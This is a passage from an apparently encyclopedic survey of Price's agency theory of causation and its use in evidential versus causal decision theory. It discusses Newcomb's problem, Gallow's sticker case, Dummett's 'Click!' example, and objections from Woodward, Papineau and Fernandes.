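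Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, tests that claim with a case in which nobody foresaw anything when the prizes were set. Santa has wrapped gifts for you and your sister, a toy for one of you and a lump of coal for the other. You are about to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts when an oracle who can see the future announces that the gift you choose will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be excellent news. According to Gallow, Price has to say that it would also cause Santa to have given you the toy.

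Gallow thinks the sticker clearly does nothing, and asks how the choice looks to someone better informed. Suppose your sister wants you to have the toy and can pay $90 to put the sticker on your gift. If you can see that the toy is inside, you know she would be wasting her money. Price could reply that agent probabilities belong to the person choosing, who cannot see inside.

Assigning the sticker at random also gives Price no reason to treat its correlation with the toy as causal. Suppose 400 families each draw lots to place the sticker, and the toy is equally likely to be in either gift. About 200 people put the sticker on their own gift, and about half of them get the toy, as do about half of those who put it on their sister's gift. The sticker therefore has no measurable effect across all the families. The oracle announces a toy to about 200 of them, and in this group everyone who put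 the sticker on their own gift has the toy and no one else does. In a drug trial, researchers would attribute a perfect correlation that appeared only in such a subgroup to selection, and Price needs some other reason to treat it as causal here.

Gallow also has a different account of the simple coin game. If the oracle has said that a coin will land tails, buying a ticket that pays out on heads is a mistake, even though the chance of heads is still 50%. Gallow agrees that versions of CDT that rely on chances give terrible advice here. He blames their account of what would happen if one bought the ticket, and thinks a causalist can correct it without giving up CDT. A causalist who follows him can bet on Tails when the news does not depend on her choice, and can still refuse to choose an option merely because it would bring good news when it does.

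Christopher Hitchcock would change the decision rule instead. As Gallow describes the proposal, an agent first takes account of her ordinary evidence, then supposes that she acts, and finally adds what she knows from the future. This rule gives the same recommendation about the sticker as Price does, but Santa's decision remains causally independent of the sticker. One can therefore act on supernatural evidence without adopting EviCausalism.

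### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long pointed out that they leave with a million dollars while two-boxers leave with a thousand. Lewis answered that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Joyce adds that a one-boxer who finds the million must admit that the money was there whatever she chose, so taking only one box cost her $1,000.

Earlier evidentialists usually accepted that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes, but denied that this mattered. Price rejects the claim itself. If the choice affects the prediction, she would have found the opaque box empty and left with only $1,000, which is $999,000 less than she got by taking one box. A causalist can insist on her own reading of "would have", but Price then asks why that reading should guide choice. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that attempts to justify two-boxing always return to the same conditionals.

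Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that Price's denial gives him an advantage, because two-boxers have always made a similar one. A two-boxer with an empty opaque box denies that she would have been rich if she had left the $1,000 behind. Each side judges the other by standards the other rejects. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think this makes both choices look absurd without showing that either is irrational.

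They also suggest that a causalist can escape Price's charge of inconsistency by betting on Heads in the coin game. Price had described such a person as a table-thumping objectivist about chance, and doubted that anyone really held the view. The view is consistent, but someone who bet on Heads for 100 rounds would win about $100, while someone who bet on Tails would win $4,950. Price's analogy is therefore a problem for causalists who find that result unacceptable, and Lewis's remarks about inadmissible evidence suggest that he should have found it so.

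In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells objects to inferring rationality from wealth when people have different opportunities. He imagines an observer who puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, the one-boxers will be richer, but only because of their eye color. Similarly, a predictor might scan brains for a trait that one-boxers usually have. People with the trait usually get a chance at the million, unlike most people without it.

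This is a good answer when the predictor uses a brain scan, but Price already recommends two-boxing in that case. A lottery would spread the trait evenly between the groups, and the two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer. With a seer, the one-boxers would be richer even though the groups had the same traits. Wells could still say that the groups had different opportunities because their boxes differed, but he counts something as an opportunity only if it is outside the agent's control, and Price denies that the contents of the box are outside the agent's control.

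Wells has a second case in which a fair coin settles everyone's opportunities. It puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box, which the player can buy for $3,000 or take for free. A predictor then forecasts which she will do and sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy. Otherwise he sets the light at random. The player can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 not to look. With a perfect predictor, the average results before any fee are:

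| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| All rounds | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will buy the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance, so she pays not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

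Price can agree with the causalist if the predictor relies on psychology, because a free choice then gives no evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is a seer, EviCausalism has the same difficulty as with the sticker. Once the light is on, buying raises the probability of a cheque from two thirds to one, so it counts as a cause of the cheque's being there. Yet half of all buyers and half of those who pay nothing find a cheque. A lottery held among players who have already seen the light on would favour buying, while one that counted every round would favour taking the box for free. Price's test gives a clear answer only if he specifies which group to use.

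### Limits that Price accepts

Price does not claim that EviCausalism solves every Newcomb problem. The view implies that causal and evidential dependence go together, but leaves open whether either is present. Some cases between the seer and the realistic predictor may be hard to classify, and a lottery is not an infallible guide to them. A hidden common cause might influence both the lottery and the prediction, or using a lottery might itself change the outcome, as in Nozick's original story, where the predictor penalises players who choose at random.

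Price also discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million seems free to take both boxes and prove the prediction wrong. If she still believes that taking both boxes goes with an empty box, it is unclear how she can think she has a choice. Price treats this as the same puzzle as how someone could try to cause an event when she already knows whether it has occurred, and he does not claim to have solved it.

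His theory also requires agents to see their own acts as uncaused while they deliberate. A case of Arif Ahmed's shows how awkward this can be. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes Alice, who believes that her choices are free but also determined by the past. She must take one of two bets. The first pays $1 if the past determined that she would take it, and loses $10 otherwise. The second pays $10 if the past determined that she would take the first, and loses $1 otherwise. CDT recommends the second bet, which is $9 better whatever the past was like. But if Alice takes it, the past did not determine that she would take the first, so she loses $1. If she takes the first bet, she is guaranteed to win $1.

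A lottery does not help Alice, because she thinks the past determines lotteries too. If she relies on the connection between her choice and the past, EviCausalism implies that her choice causes the past to have been a certain way. If she treats her choice as uncaused, she has to set aside the determinism that gave her a reason to accept the first bet. Price acknowledges the general danger when he describes EviCausalism as "a rope that binds causation to the fate of free will", since if no one ever chooses freely, he has to explain how smoking can still cause cancer.

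## Saying "Click!" to keep bills away: can rational action define causation?

Price's argument for taking one box relies on a seer, but a free act could be correlated with an earlier event without any predictor. In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a man who finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. The man does this for several months, looks for an ordinary explanation and finds none. Dummett thought it would then be rational for him to say "Click!" so that the next letter would not be a bill.

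One might object that the envelope either already contains a bill or does not, so saying "Click!" is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett answered that the man may believe he is preventing anyone from having sent him a bill the day before, rather than turning a bill into a letter from a friend.

Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging the man 2 pence each time he says the word. Suppose a quarter of his letters are bills when he keeps quiet, and each bill is for £1, or 240 old pence. Silence then costs him an average of 60 pence per envelope, while saying "Click!" costs him 2 pence. But whatever is in a given envelope, he seems to be 2 pence better off saying nothing. So he should say "Click!" according to EDT, but keep quiet according to the dominance principle.

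### Dummett's dilemma

In 1954 Dummett held that a cause starts a process and so cannot come later than its effect, which made "Click!" only a "quasi-cause" of the missing bill. By 1964 he was describing such cases as backward causation. He did not think much depended on the label. In a passage that Price and Weslake quote, he asks why we should not use such a regularity in the same way as those that run from earlier to later. According to CDT, however, the man should pay his tuppence if "Click!" is a cause and save it if "Click!" is only a quasi-cause.

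A causalist needs some way to tell whether saying "Click!" causes fewer bills to arrive, and Price and Liu argue that she has no good one. Suppose she uses a test that does not mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. This makes her an objectivist, who puts causal facts before rational choice. She then has to say why anyone should respect the rule when people who ignore it receive fewer bills. Price and Liu think a different test would not help, because one can always imagine a reliable correlation that fails the test and is just as useful.

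Suppose instead that she lets rational action settle what counts as a cause, as subjectivists do. She then has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can apply CDT, so she cannot use CDT to decide whether to say it. She also needs an account of rationality that does not rely on causes, and Price and Liu presume that only the evidentialist has one. She cannot settle the matter by appealing to what would have happened had the man kept quiet, because that is in dispute too.

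An evidentialist who argues like this might seem committed to acting on every correlation she meets. To show otherwise, Price and Liu invent a character called Devi, who asks the causalist in each case whether people who follow evidentialist advice end up better off. People who quit smoking because of the statistics do no better, so Devi smokes. She claims that her act is a cause only when the causalist concedes that evidentialists do better in the long run. The causalist has to explain the smoking case without assuming disputed causal facts, but that seems possible, since researchers could in principle count how many of these quitters have the gene.

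### What a causalist can reply

An objectivist can agree with Dummett about the envelopes. If an outcome follows a freely chosen act for months and nobody can find another explanation, she has some reason to suspect that the act influences the outcome, even backwards in time. She need not be confident of this for CDT to recommend the act. With the figures above, saying "Click!" gains the man 58 pence per envelope if it works and loses him 2 if it doesn't, so under CDT he should pay as long as he thinks the chance that it works is greater than 1 in 30. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000.

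The example is therefore a problem for CDT only if the man is practically certain that the word has no influence. But if he is also certain that nothing else links the word to the bills, he ought to regard the past few months as a coincidence. In that case, even an evidentialist has no reason to expect the pattern to continue with the next envelope. Dummett would have disagreed, because he thought that relying on "Click!" was no more superstitious than believing in causal laws, which also rest on observed regularities. The objectivist has to explain why some regularities deserve trust and others do not, and time order alone does not explain this.

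A causalist who prefers the subjectivist option can deny that evidentialists have the only account of rationality. If she finds it obvious that two-boxing is rational, she can infer that one-boxing does not cause the million to be there. Her position is consistent, but CDT then gives her no argument for two-boxing, because she has already assumed that two-boxing is rational to work out what causes what.

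She can also reject subjectivism altogether, on the grounds that rational action is a poor guide to what causes what, even where nobody disputes the right choice. The agency theory is a detailed attempt to show that rational action is a good guide, so whether it succeeds matters to the dilemma.

### The circle in "bringing about"

The theory seems circular, because it explains causing in terms of bringing about, which sounds like another word for causing. Menzies and Price answered in 1993 that we learn what bringing about is by doing it, before we have any causal concepts. Price still thinks this is a fair answer, but he now prefers to avoid the question. He describes his project as a kind of anthropology that explains why creatures like us came to talk about causes, rather than an analysis of what causation is. Our ancestors had to be agents to start talking this way, but they did not have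 to think of themselves as agents. The anthropologist can use causal terms to describe what they did without circularity, because she is not learning the concept herself.

Price concedes that neither answer would satisfy someone who wants to know what a world must contain for causation to exist. Agency is itself a case of causation, so it would be circular to explain causation as made out of agency.

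Menzies's version has the further problem of being circular. It relies on CDT to determine which means are effective, so we have to know what A causes before we can apply the definition. Learning by doing does not remove this circularity. Menzies could try to specify the relevant chances without mentioning causes, for instance by holding fixed everything that has happened up to the moment of choice. Saying "Click!" would then make no difference to the bills, but only because the method fixes the whole past, and he would have to justify using time order just as the objectivist must.

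He could instead accept that the account is circular, since a circular account can still show how two concepts are connected. Menzies and Price mention this option in their 1993 paper but decline it. Accepting circularity would also prevent the theory from settling whether one-boxing causes anything, because each side could put its own view of causes into the definition.

### Earthquakes and intelligent trees

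Friction between continental plates causes earthquakes, but no agent can bring about the friction. Menzies and Price considered saying that an agent who could move the plates would produce earthquakes by doing so. They rejected this because such conditionals can mislead. For example, trying to test a thing can change how it is disposed to behave. They argued instead that when one event is a means to another, this is due to intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If the plates share those features with something people can manipulate, we can infer that the friction is a cause too.

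Woodward objected that a model of tectonic plates may resemble them closely but still mislead seismologists, because processes that hardly matter in a small model can matter greatly at full size. He argued that the model has to resemble the plates in its causal processes, so the agency theory needs causal notions. Price replied that Woodward also believes in causes where nobody will ever intervene, such as inside the sun, and must have some principle for extending the concept that far. Menzies and Price can use the same principle.

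That reply works better for Price's later theory than for the original one. Woodward never tried to explain causation in non-causal terms, so he can appeal freely to causal resemblance. In 1993 Menzies and Price hoped to analyse causation without relying on causal concepts, so they could not use everything he uses.

The appeal to similar situations also explains why causes do not depend on how powerful an agent is. Someone who can move pebbles but not boulders can reason from pebbles to boulders, so she will recognise the same causal relations as someone stronger. Menzies and Price allowed one exception, for Dummett's imaginary intelligent trees, which can observe and think but cannot act, and so would have no concept of a cause. A world inhabited only by these trees could still contain causes, since we can describe it using our own concept, as we do with colours no one sees.

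### The wrong stone and the wrong pill

In a harder case for the theory, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle at the same moment. Suzy throws harder, so her stone breaks the bottle and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Only Suzy's throw caused the breakage. But if both children have perfect aim, the bottle is certain to break whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw does not raise the probability of breakage and is not a cause under the theory. If each child hits nine times out of ten, either throw raises that probability from 90% to 99%, so both throws are causes under the theory.

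Throwing stones at bottles generally makes them break, but this does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, since both threw stones. Tracing the steps in between works better. Throwing a stone makes it likely that the stone will hit the bottle, a hit makes it likely that the bottle will break, and only Suzy's stone hit. But causation does not always pass along a chain. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves his life, but the boulder did not save him. Some causes also make their effects less likely. If a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole, and by luck the ball curves back and drops in, the kick caused the hole-in-one even though kicks like that usually prevent one.

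Defenders of the theory can point out that these cases also trouble most attempts to define causation through probabilities or through what would have happened otherwise. They can also restrict the theory to general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, but it would then leave out particular causes such as Suzy's throw. Suzy had no reason to throw as a means of breaking the bottle, because she knew that Billy would throw and the bottle would break anyway, so facts about rational choice do not seem to determine which stone broke it.

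Woodward describes an experimenter who freely gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own. The patients recover more often because they believe in the treatment, so giving them the drug is an effective means to recovery. Swallowing the drug raises the probability of recovery even when the experimenter's act is free, so by the 1993 definition, swallowing it causes recovery. Woodward concludes that the definition needs interventions, which change one thing so that any effect has to come through that thing.

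Price says Woodward is "entirely right" about this. He now treats the results of free action as a first guide to causes, which people learn to correct, much as a shopper learns not to trust the colour of a tie under unusual lighting. A dummy pill would provide the correction here. But the experimenter has to suspect that belief can cause recovery to know that a dummy pill is the right comparison, so she needs some causal knowledge before she can apply the corrected test.

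### Which way causes run

In 1993 Menzies and Price thought that beings unlike us might lack the concept of a cause, as the trees do, but could not have a different version of it. Price later decided that they could. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that the direction of causation reflects the standpoint of a deliberating agent. Such an agent sees some matters as open to her decision, directly or indirectly, and treats everything else as fixed. She has to treat as fixed whatever she knows or could find out before choosing, because she cannot base her decision on a fact and also regard that fact as something the decision will settle. We can find out much more about the past than about the future, so we treat the past as fixed and think of our acts as causing later events.

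Price then imagines agents in a part of the universe where physical processes such as the spread of heat run in the opposite direction in time. Their past would be our future, and they would regard as causes what we regard as effects. He thinks neither group would be mistaken. He compares "cause" to "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border apply to those on the other. Foreigners are real, and there are facts about where they live, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking.

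He also finds a milder variation in more familiar cases. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some. We do not consider the stranger's visit a serious possibility, so we treat his absence as part of the fixed background, though someone with different interests might not.

Price's account of deliberation does not fit "Click!" easily. The man could find out what is in the envelope before he speaks, by opening it or holding it up to the light. He ought therefore to treat its contents as fixed, and then he cannot regard the word as a means to keeping bills away. Dummett accepted that an envelope opened just before the man says "Click!" would not contain a bill. But if the man ever saw a bill inside and then said "Click!", the regularity would fail. To count the word as a cause, Price would have to treat as fixed only what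 the man actually knows, or suppose that he has no way of looking.

Woodward thinks such views make causation too subjective. He argues that means and ends would still be connected even if nobody could use the connection, and that it would be "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our abilities create it. He also asks why evolution would have given animals the ability to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations. Price denies that our abilities create causal connections, any more than our eyesight creates colours. On evolution, he points out that a creature that could not tell here from there would not survive for long, even though nothing in the world is intrinsically "here" or "now".

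Price also thinks the objectivist's position is less secure than it looks. He describes a region of space that we can reach only through two wormholes. If we send a clock through each, the two clocks run in opposite directions in time when they come out. The wormhole we take determines which events in the region we could use to influence which others, and Price sees no further fact about which way causation runs there.

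These cases mostly reverse causal relations without showing that people invented them. One can accept that practical concerns explain why we have the concept of a cause and still hold that the concept picks out something independent of anyone's perspective. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) distinguishes several ways concepts might depend on us, some of which an objectivist may be able to accept. In *The practical arrow*, a later commentary on her work, Price argues that although physics explains how we can predict the results of our acts, we cannot explain why those results never lie in the past without mentioning our own orientation in time.

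### Explaining agency by causation

Papineau uses a barometer example to explain the same facts in the opposite order. High atmospheric pressure and a high reading usually occur together. Suppose the pressure is high on half of all days, and someone turns the needle to "high" on days he picks without regard to the weather. The pressure will be high on only about half of those days, so turning the needle does not improve the weather. The link from pressure to reading is more robust, because high pressure tends to raise the reading however it came about.

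Price would say that the free act of turning the needle breaks the correlation. Papineau agrees, but he attributes this to the fork asymmetry: the decision to turn the needle and the state of the atmosphere are independent causes of the reading, so they are uncorrelated. Human choices are one instance of this pattern, which would exist without them. On this view, even an intelligent tree could tell causes from effects if it had good enough records.

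Price had objected that causation could have a direction even in a world without this pattern, such as one where heat had spread evenly and nothing large-scale ever changed. Papineau answers that we can imagine causes in such a world but that it could not contain any. He compares the reduction of causal direction to probabilities with the reduction of temperature to the motion of molecules, which people also had to discover.

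If Papineau is right, objectivists can answer Price and Liu, because he offers a test for causes that does not mention choice and then explains why causes that pass it are useful to agents. His test might even favour paying for "Click!", if the correlation with missing bills persisted no matter how the man came to say the word.

But Nancy Cartwright pointed out a gap in the barometer argument. A correlation that is not robust changes in strength but need not disappear, so turning the needle might still make some difference to the pressure. Papineau suggests, as one reply, that a link of varying strength should not count as causal, because people making decisions need to know how much difference an act will make. This reply uses the needs of agents to decide what counts as a cause, which is closer to Price's approach than Papineau intended. He also leaves open exactly how human freedom follows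 from the probabilities.

*A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) combines parts of both approaches. On Fernandes's account, A is a cause of B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in what she calls proper deliberation, would be good evidence that B obtains. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it for that purpose gives adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. The words "for the sake of" have the same role as the motives in Price's argument about the chocolate lover.

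Fernandes means this as a claim about causal relations themselves as well as our concept of them, unlike Price when he takes an anthropological approach. She agrees with him that deliberation undermines evidence about the past because deliberation comes before the decision. She explains why deliberation comes first by appealing to physics and to statistical accounts of why we know more about the past than about the future. She allows that such accounts may correctly identify which relations are causal, but argues that we still need her theory to explain why anyone should care about those relations when deciding what to do.
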